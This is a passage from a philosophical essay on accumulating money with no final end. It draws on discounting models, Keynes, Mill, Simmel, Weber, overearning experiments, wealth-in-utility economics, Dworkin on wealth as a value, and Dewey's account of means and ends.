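where δ is the discount factor. One solution is that V is zero at every date. Otherwise V must grow by a factor of 1/δ each period. With δ at 0.95, it could run 100, 105.3, 110.8 and so on, reaching about 16,900 after a hundred periods. Every number is correct given the next one. Marx's merchant, whose money grew by a tenth each round, satisfies the same equation with δ equal to 1/1.1.

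But the starting value of 100 is arbitrary, since the equation works equally well starting from 7 or from a million. The 100 equals 0.95 times 105.3, which equals 0.95² times 110.8, and however far we go, the whole 100 still lies in the future. The transversality condition would require that remainder to shrink to zero, which happens only if the starting value is zero. Conee's accounting led to the same conclusion about the endless chain.

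Markets sometimes seem to produce the growing solution. Imagine a certificate that pays no dividend and that nobody enjoys owning. Investors want a return of 5.3% a year, so one of them will pay $100 for it today if she expects to sell it for $105.30 next year. Her buyer will pay that if he expects to sell it for $110.88 a year later, and so on. None of these investors need be foolish. Money works partly like this too. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects other people to accept it.

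If everyone knows the last day on which anyone will trade the certificate, nobody will buy it that day, so nobody will buy it the day before, and so on, which makes its price zero from the start. Even without a last day, its price eventually exceeds what buyers can afford. If the buyers together have a million dollars and their wealth grows at 3% a year, the certificate will cost more than all of it after about 420 years.

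More importantly, each investor can sell the certificate and buy dinner. The certificate is valuable to her because of what she can buy with it, even though its price depends only on later prices. The trader may also sell at a profit, but her only use for the proceeds is to hold them until next year.

Keynes describes someone much like her. His "purposive" man cares more about the remote results of his actions than about their quality or their immediate effects. He doesn't love his cat but his cat's kittens, and not even the kittens but the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. Jam interests him only if it is jam tomorrow and "never jam to-day". If he values each generation of cats only for the next, V(t) = δV(t + 1) describes his affections exactly, with no term for enjoying the cat he has now.

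Keynes thinks, though, that the man keeps looking to later results because he hopes to give what he does a "spurious and delusive immortality". If so, he has a final end, even if he pursues it ineffectively. Keynes also distinguishes the love of money as a possession, which he calls a somewhat disgusting morbidity, from the love of money as a means to enjoyment. The purposive man doesn't fit neatly into either group, because he treats money as a means but keeps postponing the enjoyment.

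Keynes thought that people in 1930 should keep accumulating. He expected the world to need avarice for at least another hundred years, and he thought it would remain reasonable to be purposive for other people after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. A man who saves so that his grandchildren can spend has a purpose. Keynes's main example of compound interest also includes spending. He calculated that every £1 Francis Drake brought home in 1580 had become £100,000, but he assumed that Britain left only half of the return to accumulate abroad and brought the other half home to enjoy.

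### Getting her to spend

Discounting stops the endless waiting when the discount rate exceeds the growth rate, but the money must still be for something, such as the party. If no date has a payoff, the total is zero whatever the discount factor. The discount rate also doesn't always reflect how anyone feels about the future. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, notes that if the population grows at 3%, the planner must discount by at least 3% "for mathematical reasons alone", because otherwise no best plan exists.

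A deadline makes the woman hold her party on the last day. If the deadline is in a hundred years, she spends $13,150, and if someone adds a year, she waits another year. When Koopmans set a deadline for his growing society, he got an "irrational and arbitrary pile-up of consumption" towards the end of the century, while the capital ran down to nothing. But a deadline gives the trader no reason to spend. Her money is worth nothing to her on the last day, so by the equation it is worth nothing on the day before, and so on back to the present.

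She could instead commit to a plan, for example by paying a caterer now for a party in fifty years. This guarantees her a party worth $1,147, which is far better than nothing. But a contract for year fifty-one would have been 5% better, so she can't defend her choice as the best plan. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) takes a similar view of decisions in general. He argues that people should choose whole plans rather than single actions, but that finding the optimal plan can't be the goal. Decision-making becomes "a non-terminating process without a precise target". That sounds sensible for someone who wants to give a party. The trader would also spend if she committed to a plan, but she has no reason to commit to one.

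Perhaps she should settle for a party that is good enough. If $1,000 is enough, she can hold it after forty-eight years. Peter Vallentyne points out a problem with this in *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). If spending $1,000 is satisfactory, waiting for a larger sum must be satisfactory too, and the same goes for every later year. So she can do something satisfactory every year and still never hold the party. Vallentyne suggests that she judge whole strategies instead. Any strategy that eventually produces a good enough party is then permissible, but waiting for ever isn't. This works only if she knows what a good enough party costs. That amount is Aristotle's limit again, and the trader has no end that could set it.

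Shiell's remedy is to forbid consumption from ever falling. People must consume less after a splurge, so the ban rules out splurges and removes the incentive to save for one. If Koopmans's growing society starts with less capital than the golden rule level, its best remaining plan is to build up capital to that level and stay there. Shiell also asks why such a principle, if it has merit, should be a side constraint and not part of the planner's objective. Shiell therefore offers a revised objective that penalises any departure from the golden rule, upwards or downwards, so that more is no longer always better.

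Both versions require a highest level of consumption that society can sustain. The woman's account has no such level, because it pays 5% however large it gets. Under the ban she can't hold a single party and then stop, but she can live on the interest, which is $5 a year if she starts now. If she first waits ten years, she can have $8.14 a year forever, and by year twenty-six she will have had more in total. Waiting longer is better still, so she faces the same puzzle again. The trader already obeys the ban, because she spends nothing every year and so her consumption never falls.

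## When money becomes an end in itself

The simplest explanation for why a woman never spends her money is that she likes having it. Most people would say the same of the trader. She tells everyone that she wants money only for what it can buy, but she has piled it up for her whole career and bought nothing with it, so she obviously loves it and either hasn't noticed or won't admit it.

If they are right, she has a final end, so she isn't a pure accumulator. People can come to love money, and there are good accounts of how it happens. But people and even animals also pile up or cling to things they don't love, so a hoard by itself is only weak evidence that its owner loves what is in it.

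### Mill's heap of pebbles

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill gave a classic account of how money becomes an end in itself. He held that people desire only happiness for its own sake, and faced the objection that some people also desire virtue that way. He agreed that they do, but said that virtue had become part of their happiness, and he used the love of money to show how this could happen.

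Money, he says, is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and it is worth only what it will buy. But people associate money with the things it brings them until they also want the money for itself, and often they want to have it more than they want to use it. The wish to have it can keep growing while their wishes for everything it could buy fade. By then, having money makes them happy and lacking it makes them unhappy, so it is part of their happiness, as music might be.

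On this account, the trader first wanted money for a house or a holiday, then came to want it for its own sake as well, and later lost interest in the house and the holiday, though she still describes her motives as she did at twenty-five.

Mill also describes habit, which looks similar from outside. He says that a person with a settled purpose may carry it out without thinking of any pleasure in it, and that habit can make us desire a thing only because we will it, when we used to will it because we desired it. The trader may get up at six and trade just because she always does. Mill adds that the force of habit is no sign that a thing is good in itself.

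### Looking at the next stone

Simmel's *The Philosophy of Money* (1978), which first appeared in German in 1900, also explains why turning means into ends is so often useful.

Simmel starts from the idea that value spreads between connected things. A whole family shares in the disgrace of one member, and readers are kind to a great poet's weak works because of the good ones. In the same way, a means acquires some of the value of its end. At this stage the means has that value only because it is useful for the end, and loses it as soon as someone finds an easier way to the same end.

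On Simmel's view, a means such as money can permanently become an end because reason doesn't choose our final ends. We need knowledge to find the right means, but we set a final end by a spontaneous act of will, which has no logical foundation. A thing has absolute value for a person, in this practical sense, when her will stops at it. She makes no logical error if it stops at something that used to be a means.

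It also tends to stop there because attention is limited, and keeping a distant end in mind uses up strength that the next step needs. Simmel concludes that the best way to reach an end is to "treat the means as if it were the end itself". Someone crossing a river on stepping stones, for example, should look at the next stone rather than the far bank. Simmel doubts that people would ever have got beyond the most primitive tasks if they had kept thinking about the purpose of everything they did.

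As competition and the division of labour increase in modern life, each purpose takes more steps to achieve, which makes the purpose itself easier to forget. People are also born into the middle of arrangements whose original purposes nobody asks about.

Money is the extreme case because it has no qualities that suit it to some purposes and not others, as a horse does. Simmel therefore calls it the "absolute means". The more things people can buy with it, the purer a means it becomes and the more they crave it. He thinks the ancient Greeks were less prone to treating money as an end because they used it mainly to buy things to consume, so its purpose was always close. In a modern economy, money mostly pays for production, which is itself a means to something else.

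Treating a means *as if* it were an end is different from having it as an end. The woman on the stepping stones watches her feet as she crosses, but she looks up when she reaches the bank. Yudkowsky's sensible planner drops a shortcut once it stops working. If the trader has focused on making money for thirty years, she may value money for its own sake, or she may simply not have stopped to consider what it is for. Simmel's account of attention is consistent with both possibilities.

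Simmel's account of misers is more decisive. He thinks that in the purest kind of avarice, the miser wants nothing beyond money and doesn't even imagine what he could buy with it. The power stored up in the money satisfies him. Money in a drawer is a present ability, just as a woman who can play the piano differs from one who can't, even when neither is playing, because her nerves and muscles are in a certain state. It is also an unusually reliable ability, and it can't disappoint its owner as a house might by turning out to be damp, because there is nothing to discover about money. Simmel thinks old people are especially likely to become misers, because pleasures and ideals lose their attraction with age and only power still appeals.

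If the trader were a miser like this, it would explain rather well why she says she wants money only for what it can buy, though there is nothing she wants to buy. Perhaps she values its power to buy things, which she would lose by spending it. She would then resemble the owners of Korsgaard's luxurious instruments, who value them for their own sakes but only while they are useful. She would stop trading if she heard that the currency would be worthless tomorrow, even though she would have had a final end all along.

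Other steps in the sequence can also become ends. Kemple (2018), in *Infinite Ends and the Tempo of Life*, compares Simmel's miser with his spendthrift, who enjoys spending money as much as the miser enjoys having it. Simmel's example is the Prince de Conti, who sent a lady a diamond worth four or five thousand francs. When she returned it, he had it crushed and used the powder to dry the ink on his reply. Simmel also mentions a thrifty mother whose children teased her for taking the leftover medicine after an illness in the family. She had paid for it, so she wanted somebody to take it even though nobody needed it any more.

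### An end that is always further on

Another of Simmel's claims seems to help the trader. He observes that no goal we reach gives final satisfaction, because each one turns out to be a stage on the way to something else. An ultimate purpose is like the horizon, which is no closer after a long walk. He concludes that it is "only a function or a request", namely a demand that we treat no particular goal as the last one. Turning means into ends is then less irrational, because "in the last analysis, ends are only means".

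Simmel's observation doesn't show that nobody really has a final end. If it did, the trader would differ from the rest of us only in being more honest. Like Hobbes's restless people, we can want one thing after another and still want each for its own sake at the time. A man who climbs a hill for the view may see a higher hill from the top and climb that too, but he didn't climb the first in order to reach the second.

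The demand to keep looking for a further end also gives the trader nothing to work for. If she obeys it, she has to ask what the money is for, and she has already said that it is for nothing else. If she ignores it, she is treating money as her final end, which is what people mean when they say she loves it.

### Weber's businessmen

Max Weber, in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), doubted that people naturally want more and more money. He describes a farm worker who was paid one mark an acre and mowed two and a half acres a day, earning 2.50 marks. When his employer raised the rate to 1.25 marks, hoping to speed up the harvest, the man could have mowed three acres and earned 3.75 marks. Instead he stopped at two acres, which earned him the same 2.50 marks he needed for the life he was used to.

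Weber asks how anyone came to think differently. He answers that some Protestants regarded hard work in a calling as a duty to God and success in it as a sign of God's favour, but distrusted spending money on pleasure. People who earn a lot and feel forbidden to spend it on pleasure tend to accumulate capital. The early Puritans therefore had a final end, and wealth was a by-product of pursuing it and evidence of God's favour. Their successors lost much of the faith but kept the habits. Weber thinks that by Benjamin Franklin's time, making money had become an end in itself, or even an obligation.

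Weber says that if someone asked these businessmen why they never rested, some would mention their children and grandchildren. He thinks the more accurate answer is that business had become a necessary part of their lives. He calls this irrational from the point of view of personal happiness, because the man exists for the sake of his business. Elsewhere he adds that nothing is irrational in itself, only from a particular point of view, just as a life of prayer looks irrational to an unbeliever.

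All Weber's businessman gets from his wealth is the sense of having done his job well, so he doesn't love money in quite the way Simmel's miser does. He would go to the office even if his balance were guaranteed to grow just as fast while he stayed in bed, whereas the miser would gladly stay in bed. Weber also noticed that the pursuit of wealth in the United States had taken on the character of a sport, and a sportsman likewise wouldn't want to be given points without playing for them.

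### Working until tired

A person who keeps earning may love having money, the power it brings, or the work. Some experiments on "overearning", which *Overearning* defines as giving up leisure to earn more than one needs, suggest that she may love none of these.

In real life it is hard to tell how much money anyone needs, because a lawyer who works on Sundays may be saving for her retirement or her nephews. So the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues designed a job with almost no reasons to save. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), each participant listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a noise like someone sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners got one for every 120. They could eat their chocolates afterwards, but they knew from the start that they couldn't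 take any away.

The high earners predicted they would eat 3.75 chocolates on average, according to HuffPost. They earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. The low earners earned 2.5, so they had no such surplus.

At those averages, the high earners pressed the button about 215 times and the low earners about 300 times. If everyone had worked only until they had enough, as Weber's mower did, and enough was four chocolates, the low earners would have needed six times as many presses as the high earners. Hsee and his colleagues concluded that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough, which they call "mindless accumulation".

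It would be strange to say that the high earners loved chocolates for their own sake, apart from eating them. A second experiment makes that kind of love even less likely. People earned jokes, and a screen then showed them all their jokes within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many saw them go by too quickly to be funny. The best number was about 6.6, but people earned an average of 11.3. When the experimenters asked another group beforehand how many jokes they wanted, that group earned an average of 6.9 and reported being happier. Someone who wanted a large stock of jokes as a final end would have named a large number.

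The overearners had a good final end, which was to enjoy themselves, but they kept acquiring the means to it because they weren't thinking about that end. This illustrates Simmel's point about limited attention, but not his further step, in which the means becomes an end.

Some people may take that step. In *When enough is not enough*, Zeelenberg, Seuntjens and colleagues (2020) again found overearning in a laboratory study of 153 people, and those who scored higher on a greed questionnaire overearned more. A survey of 297 people suggested that this was because greedy people found the pursuit of wealth more important, not because they minded the work less. The researchers then ran a study on two occasions, with 185 people the first time and 133 the second. People overearned less the second time, which suggests they learned something, but they still earned too much, and greedier people still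 overearned more.

Hsee says only that people *may* behave this way with real money. The experiment used an unpleasant noise and a bowl of chocolates to deliberately leave out most of what a job involves. Mindlessness explains the trader's behavior rather poorly, though. The participants worked less when asked how much they wanted, but she has already considered what the money is for and works as much as before.

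### Points and coins

Money can also affect what people choose. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee (2003) studied how people choose when they receive points whose only value is that they can be exchanged for something else. AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes one experiment in which students could work for six minutes and receive vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes and receive pistachio. Other students received points for the same work, with more for the longer task, and could then exchange them for the same ice creams. The points made the longer task look better, even though the work and the ice cream were the same.

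Hsee found that a medium can mislead people in two other ways. It can make an uncertain reward look certain, as when a task always earns ten points but nobody knows what ten points will buy. It can also hide diminishing returns. Suppose each hour of work earns ten points, and ten points buy four chocolates but twenty buy only five. The second hour looks as good as the first to someone counting points, though it adds only one chocolate.

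These students acted for a while like people who want points for their own sake. But presumably none of them would have kept earning points if they had learned that the ice cream had melted. Their mistake was to use points as a guide to ice cream when points were a bad guide.

Animals can get stuck at an even earlier stage. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, described their failures in "The Misbehavior of Organisms" (1961). They wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box in return for food. It soon learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together "in a most miserly fashion" and dipping them in the box. The rubbing and dipping kept getting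 worse, although the raccoon received no food for it.

The Brelands' pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. They did this eagerly at first, but after some weeks they kept dropping the coins, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it didn't earn enough to eat.

The Brelands thought that learned behaviour had drifted towards the animals' instincts for handling food. Raccoons rub and dip their food, and pigs root for theirs. The raccoon was treating the coin roughly as it would treat a crayfish. Something has spread from the end to the means, as Simmel says, but the result is an animal that goes hungry because of its coins. Although it looks as if the raccoon loves money, we needn't suppose that it now has two final ends, food and coins, and is trading them off.

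### Saving at the very top

The economist Christopher Carroll argued in "Why Do the Rich Save So Much?" (2000) that the richest households save too much to be saving only for later consumption, whether their own or their heirs'. He concluded that the simplest explanation is either that they regard accumulating wealth as an end in itself, or that unspent wealth brings them something, such as power or social influence, that makes them behave as if it were an end in itself.

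*Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) explains what goes wrong in the usual models. As people in those models get richer, their spending settles into a fixed proportion of their wealth, so their saving rate levels off. Real households save a larger share of their income the richer they are, even at the very top. Many economists now deal with this by letting wealth enter the utility function directly:

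U(c, w) = u(c) + v(w)

Here c is what a person spends in a year and w is the wealth she still has. The key factor is how quickly each extra dollar loses importance in each use. Economists call this the curvature of u and v, and usually assume it is lower for wealth.

For example, suppose u(c) is −1/c and v(w) is log w, with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and consider a single year by itself. The woman should spend until one more dollar spent is worth as much to her as one more dollar kept. This happens when 1/c² = 1/w, so she spends the square root of what she keeps.

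| What she has | What she spends | What she keeps | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | 9% |
| $10.1 million | $100,000 | $10 million | 1% |
| $1.001 billion | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |

A tenth meal out matters much less to her than the first, while her pleasure in being richer fades more slowly. If v had the same shape as u, she would spend half her wealth however rich she was.

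*Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* lists several quantitative studies from 2019 to 2026 in which a term like v(w) was key to matching how much the rich save and how wealth is distributed at the top. This is good evidence that rich people care about more than spending on themselves and their heirs, but weaker evidence that they love money. A desire for power or influence, Carroll's alternative, would give the same v(w), and a lasting fear of poverty might too. An economist could also fit a v(w) to the trader from her accounts alone, whatever her motives were.

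Economists also have technical reasons for including the term. *Beveridgean Phillips Curve* (2024) puts relative wealth in the utility function, meaning the difference between a household's wealth and the average. One advantage is that the model can then handle situations, such as interest rates that stay at zero permanently, that produce anomalies in standard models. (If everybody wants to be richer than average, some of them will be disappointed, like Hobbes's two farmers with their guards.)

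That paper also cites a survey of 2,000 older Americans. More than half didn't plan to spend down their wealth in retirement, and about 65% agreed that "saving as much as I can makes me happy and fulfilled". This is close to what Mill described, though some of them may have been happy because saving made them feel safe.

### What a love of money does for her

Suppose the trader does love money. She then has a final end, and several of her difficulties disappear.

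One of them is that she never spends. The woman with the growing party fund had a reason to regret this, because never having the party was her worst option. But suppose she also enjoys having the money, and each dollar she holds gives her a fiftieth as much enjoyment every year as spending it once would. A party tonight is worth 100. If she never spends the money, her enjoyment of a balance that grows at 5% a year, discounted at 7%, adds up to about 107, so never spending it is now better than a party tonight. The value of her money no longer consists entirely of its value next year, because she also enjoys having it now.

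She is also goal-directed in the ordinary way. If she still cares about the balance when she can no longer spend it, even Kenton and colleagues' method will classify her as valuing the balance for its own sake.

Someone who loves money for its own sake can also make consistent choices, provided she specifies what she loves about it. If she loves the number of dollars, she can rank any two balances. If she loves purchasing power, as Simmel's miser does, she still needs a basket of goods to measure it by, and her love of purchasing power doesn't determine which basket to use. She could adopt the average household's basket, and as a lover of money she is at least entitled to a preference she can't justify.

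### Derek's book

Whether wealth is worth loving is a separate question. Dworkin (1980) asked it about whole societies in *Is Wealth a Value?*, a response to the legal scholar Richard Posner, who argued that judges should decide cases so as to maximise wealth.

Wealth here means what a person would pay for the things she has, if she had to, rather than how much money she has. If she pays $4 for something she would have paid $5 for, her wealth goes up by $1. A society's wealth is the total for everyone in it. Suppose a sweet manufacturer would lose $10 by switching off a noisy machine, and the doctor next door would lose $9 if it kept running. If it would cost them more than $1 to reach an agreement, a judge who wants to maximise wealth should let the machine run.

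Dworkin separates two things that Posner might mean. More wealth might be a *component* of a better society, so that a richer society is better in one respect just because it is richer. Or wealth might only be useful, because it causes other improvements, provides the materials for them, or serves as a "false target". People aim at a false target because they will then come closer to something else, such as happiness, than if they aimed at that directly. Simmel's advice to treat the next step as if it were the end turns money into a false target. So the trader may be aiming at a false target without having any further end that it serves.

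To test whether wealth is a component of value, Dworkin imagines that Derek has a book he would sell for $2 and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek without paying him and gives it to Amartya. Society is now $1 wealthier, because the person who would pay more for the book has it. Dworkin asks whether this is a gain at all, not whether it outweighs the injustice to Derek, and he thinks most people will agree that the new situation is no better in any respect.

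Dworkin adds details to address the suspicion that Amartya offers more because he will enjoy the book more. Derek is poor and ill, the book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and probably won't read it. The transfer still increases wealth by $1, but it now clearly makes the two of them less happy in total. If the original transfer seemed to have something in its favour, that was probably because we imagined Amartya enjoying the book.

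Dworkin also shows that wealth, measured this way, isn't always a consistent goal. Suppose either of two neighbours would pay $10 for a garden when the other owns it, but would sell it for $8 once it was hers. Moving the garden from the first neighbour to the second makes society wealthier, and so does moving it back. A judge could go on increasing wealth forever, like the tenant with the three flats. People more often do the opposite and value things more once they own them, which may or may not be a mistake. Dworkin says that if he won the chance to buy Wimbledon tickets for £5 he wouldn't sell them for £50, but if he lost he wouldn't pay £20 for them, so who ends up with the tickets depends on who had them first.

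He repairs this by counting a transfer as an increase in wealth only if the new owner values the thing more by both measures: what she would pay for it and what she would demand to sell it. That removes the circle, but when the two measures disagree, neither distribution is wealthier and they aren't equally wealthy either, so the judge's goal doesn't rank them.

In 1979, in a passage that Dworkin quotes, Posner wrote that he wanted to define the good as wealth, not happiness. Posner (1980), in *The Value of Wealth*, answered Dworkin by arguing that a society that aims at wealth will produce an attractive combination of happiness, rights and sharing with the less fortunate, while a society that aims directly at happiness will not. This may well be true, but it defends wealth as a means. It gives no reason to think that the extra dollar is worth anything in the case of Derek's book, where none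 of those results follow.

### What she could see in it

Dworkin's example concerns a total that nobody owns, so it doesn't refute the lover of money. He suggests that people who think a wealthier society must be better off are treating the society as if it were a person. But we can try the same test on a person. If twins lived exactly alike, except that one had an extra million in an account she would never use, mention or need, that twin would be richer, but it is hard to see how her life would be any better.

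She might reply, as Mill would, that she enjoys knowing the money is there. Anscombe would surely accept this, since "I enjoy it" is as good an answer about a bank balance as about a roller coaster. But then she wants the money for the enjoyment, and if she forgot about the account, its growth would do nothing for her. Someone who loved money more thoroughly would care whether the balance grew even if she never found out. Simmel describes collectors who come close to this. They shut their treasures away from everyone else, guard them jealously without enjoying them, and value the bare fact of owning them. We can describe a lover of money like this without contradiction, and she is consistent and goal-directed, but it is much less clear that she has told us what she sees in the money.

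Mill explains the love of money and the love of virtue in the same way. People first want each as a means, and association then makes it attractive in itself. If this explanation showed that nobody has a reason to love money for its own sake, it would also show that nobody has a reason to love honesty for its own sake, which few of his readers would accept. How a person came to want something doesn't settle whether they have a reason to want it. Mill prefers the love of virtue because it makes people useful to others, while the love of money often makes them harmful. A miser could accept that and still love money for its own sake.

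Mill's case would be stronger if lovers of money were happy, but the evidence is mixed. *Greed* (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 2,367 Dutch people and found that greedier people were less satisfied with their lives. They also had higher household incomes, though not reliably higher personal incomes. *How Do Profiles of Greed Map onto Multifaceted Well-Being?* studied students and found that the greedier ones did slightly to moderately better on all four measures of well-being. The researchers suggest that the questionnaire may partly measure ambition among students. Neither study shows what greed causes, and a person can want more of everything without loving money for its own sake. Mill also said only that someone who does love money for its own sake either is happy to have it or *thinks* he would be.

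The trader could say that she enjoys her balance, that she likes being able to buy anything, or that trading is her work and she is good at it. Each answer would give her a final end, and the first would make her fairly easy to understand. But suppose she considers them all and says that none is true. Her friends can insist that she must love money, because otherwise she would have stopped. As Piper pointed out, we can always explain behaviour by supposing a final end that it serves. By the same reasoning, we could attribute a final end to the high earners with their chocolates and a love of coins to the raccoon.

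## Dewey and other critics of means cut off from ends

The trader's friends assume that she must have a final end and that her behaviour would make sense if they could find it. The American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) denied that action needs a fixed final end to aim at, but he was just as sure that nobody can live by pursuing means alone.

### Targets and harbours

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey argues that ends serve actions, reversing the usual view that an action is a way of reaching an end beyond it. He says people first threw and shot things without any purpose. They noticed what happened, liked some of the results, and began to throw with those results in mind. Later they set up targets because having something to aim at made throwing more effective and more interesting, so the target exists for the sake of the throwing.

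Dewey uses the term "end-in-view" for a result that a person foresees and uses to decide what to do now. A sailor steers by the stars without trying to reach them. He wants to reach the harbour, but he won't stop acting when he gets there, since he will have cargo to unload. Dewey concludes that an end-in-view is a means, because it guides present action, and that every result becomes a condition of whatever we do next.

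In *Means and Ends* (1938), Dewey separates two meanings of "end" that may seem to be confused here, the idea and the result. A man's idea of the house he wants helps him to build it, but the house may turn out differently. Dewey calls only the idea an end-in-view.

A daydream isn't an end-in-view either. Many people must have wished for light without the trouble of oil and lamps, but Dewey says such a wish becomes an aim only when someone works out how to fulfill it, as Edison did. Most dreamers lack the means to get what they wish for, whereas the trader has five million dollars but no wish to use it for.

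### The price of roast pig

Dewey thinks we should judge an end partly by the means needed to reach it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he borrows a story from Charles Lamb's comic essay on the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. When the owners touch the pigs, they scorch their fingers, lick them and like the taste. From then on, whenever they want pork, they build a house, shut some pigs in it and burn it down. Dewey remarks that if the value of ends were independent of means, there would be nothing absurd about this, because the owners wanted pork and got it. It looks absurd only when we weigh the pork against the houses destroyed to get it.

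An economist could agree and still deny that she has learned anything new. The owners want somewhere to live as well as something to eat, so they lose far too much by burning down a house to cook dinner. They should light a fire in the yard instead, which they can do without liking pork any less.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* has an example that suits Dewey better. A woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. She decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all, so looking into the means has changed her end as well as her route.

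The economist will say that the woman always cared about her safety and has only learned that the lake puts it at risk. Dewey partly concedes this. He accepts that judgment eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear", although a person can examine that attachment at another time.

This concession is a problem for the trader. The woman at the ditch can decide that the lake isn't worth the danger because she holds her own safety dear. The trader can discover that a deal will take fourteen hours a day or ruin one of her suppliers, but if she holds nothing dear, she can't count either against the deal and can weigh only its financial cost.

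Dewey also thinks people change what they care about while choosing. Suppose a man usually buys cheap, durable suits, but now needs one for a job interview. He can't tell how much style matters to him until he sees the suits and considers what he will use this one for. If he gets the job, he may come to care more about style. Kreps's diner didn't know her future tastes either, but she could give each of them a probability, and her choice of restaurant didn't change them.

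In 1932 Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means that could serve different ends, and economists usually take those ends as given. For Dewey, this omits the part of deliberation in which people work out what to want. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he says that people deliberate because they have run into trouble with something they are already doing and need to find a way to go on, not because they need an inducement to act.

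### When an end no longer guides the means

In *Means and Ends*, Dewey replied to an essay by Leon Trotsky, who had argued that an end justifies the means but must itself be justified. Trotsky thought an end was justified if it led to greater human power over nature and to the abolition of people's power over one another. Dewey agreed that only consequences can justify a means. He concluded that revolutionaries must examine every available means to find out whether it would liberate anyone.

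Trotsky deduced his means, class struggle, from what he took to be the supreme law of history. Dewey compares him to a doctor who deduces the only way to health from one law of biology, without further examination. Class struggle might still be a good means, Dewey says, but someone would have to examine its actual effects and the different ways of conducting it. A revolutionary who doesn't do this can sincerely talk about liberation every day without letting it affect anything he does.

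Someone who says she makes money for her family could be in the same position. If she never asks whether her long hours do her family any good, and would keep working them even if she learned that they didn't, then she is aiming at money rather than at her family's good, even though she gives her family as the reason.

Dewey thinks a sincere attachment to one end is not much safer, because a person absorbed in it can overlook everything else that follows from pursuing it. He accuses statesmen and captains of industry of this, and adds that everybody does it when they want something badly enough.

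### Why Dewey doesn't help the trader

The regress argument seems to apply to Dewey, because if every end is also a means, each thing would get its value from the next. He uses a version of that argument in *Human Nature and Conduct* against people who sacrifice the present to the future. He asks whether we should postpone the future's value as well once it becomes the present, "and so on indefinitely".

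Dewey stops the regress in the present. A man who builds a house thinks about living in it, but he may die or move away before it is finished. Dewey holds that thinking about future uses is worthwhile because it helps the man do his present job well and gives the job meaning. A skilled craftsman who enjoys his work also knows that someone will use what he makes, and this knowledge is part of his enjoyment.

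Dewey accepts that people value some things for their own sake, which is all that a final end requires. But he rejects the idea that these things must be fixed in advance and come at the end of a course of action. Fesmire says in *Useful for What?* (2016) that critics often misread Dewey as attacking intrinsic value altogether. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey says that pupils should at some point enjoy even arithmetic for its own sake, as they might enjoy a poem, and that those who never do will make poorer use of it as a tool.

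Dewey would therefore accept the trader's lack of a final end if she found something worth doing along the way, but she says that she doesn't value trading for its own sake either. His harshest remarks are about this kind of activity. He says that when people separate production from any satisfaction in making or using things, they have no standard left except speed and quantity. He also describes a "practical man" who treats everything he does as a mere instrument for some later good, and says of him, "When the future arrives it is only after all another despised present."

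People often defend such activity by calling it useful. Fesmire quotes Dewey's reply, "useful for what?" Dewey thought that people who honestly examined the consequences of much of their work at home, in factories and in offices would probably conclude that it did more harm than good.

### What profit is for

In his discussion of money-making in *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey compares an investor choosing between a bond and a stock with a person choosing between becoming a merchant and becoming a schoolteacher. The investor can calculate the answer because he has already decided to be an investor. The other person can't, because she is deciding what sort of person to be. Dewey thinks Jeremy Bentham and his followers went wrong by treating the second choice like the first, as if pleasure came in units like dollars.

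He also thinks that business calculation never addresses what to do with the profit, apart from investing it in more business. He observes that "We do not eat money, or wear it, or marry it". A man who puts business before his family and country makes a choice about what is good, but he makes it "as a man, not as a business man".

On this view, economists can ignore the uses of money only because those uses are always there. People support families and churches, buy cars, seek political influence and want others to respect them. Bazzoli and Dutraive, in *Economic Issues in John Dewey's Social Philosophy*, find a similar idea in lectures Dewey gave around 1900. Dewey treats the economy as an extension of the way any living thing meets its needs from its surroundings. As human needs become more complicated, a demand for some product is often really a demand for recognition. Someone who accepted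 this might first ask whose recognition the trader who buys nothing is seeking.

Dewey says that mere means, completely cut off from ends, are abnormal and "in the strict sense impossible". If this is a point about the word "means", it is true but shows little. Money that serves no end isn't a means, so the trader is wrong to call it one, but she could keep accumulating it whatever she called it.

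If Dewey means that people never live like this, his own practical man seems to come close. Dewey answers that people by nature need some satisfaction in the present, so the practical man finds it after work, in sensual pleasures or conventional kinds of culture. That may well be true of human beings, but it wouldn't apply to an agent that had no such nature and felt no lack when it finished work.

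Dewey allows that people can make money for the sake of the activity. Business then gives them room for daring, rivalry, imagination and skill. Weber noticed a similar sporting attitude to business in America. Dewey compares business pursued this way to steeplechasing and stamp collecting, and says we should examine its place among a person's other activities just as we would for those pursuits. An agent who pursues business for its own sake has a final end.

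### Whether the distinction survives

The philosopher Lowell Nissen argued that Dewey fails to abolish the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value. One of his objections is that means and ends aren't related symmetrically. A patient has an operation for the sake of her health, but she doesn't want health for the sake of the operation. She needn't value the operation as much as her health either, and would skip it if she could get well without it. Nissen also thinks Dewey confuses a goal with the plan for reaching it and overlooks means that never become part of the result, such as the scaffolding used to build a house.

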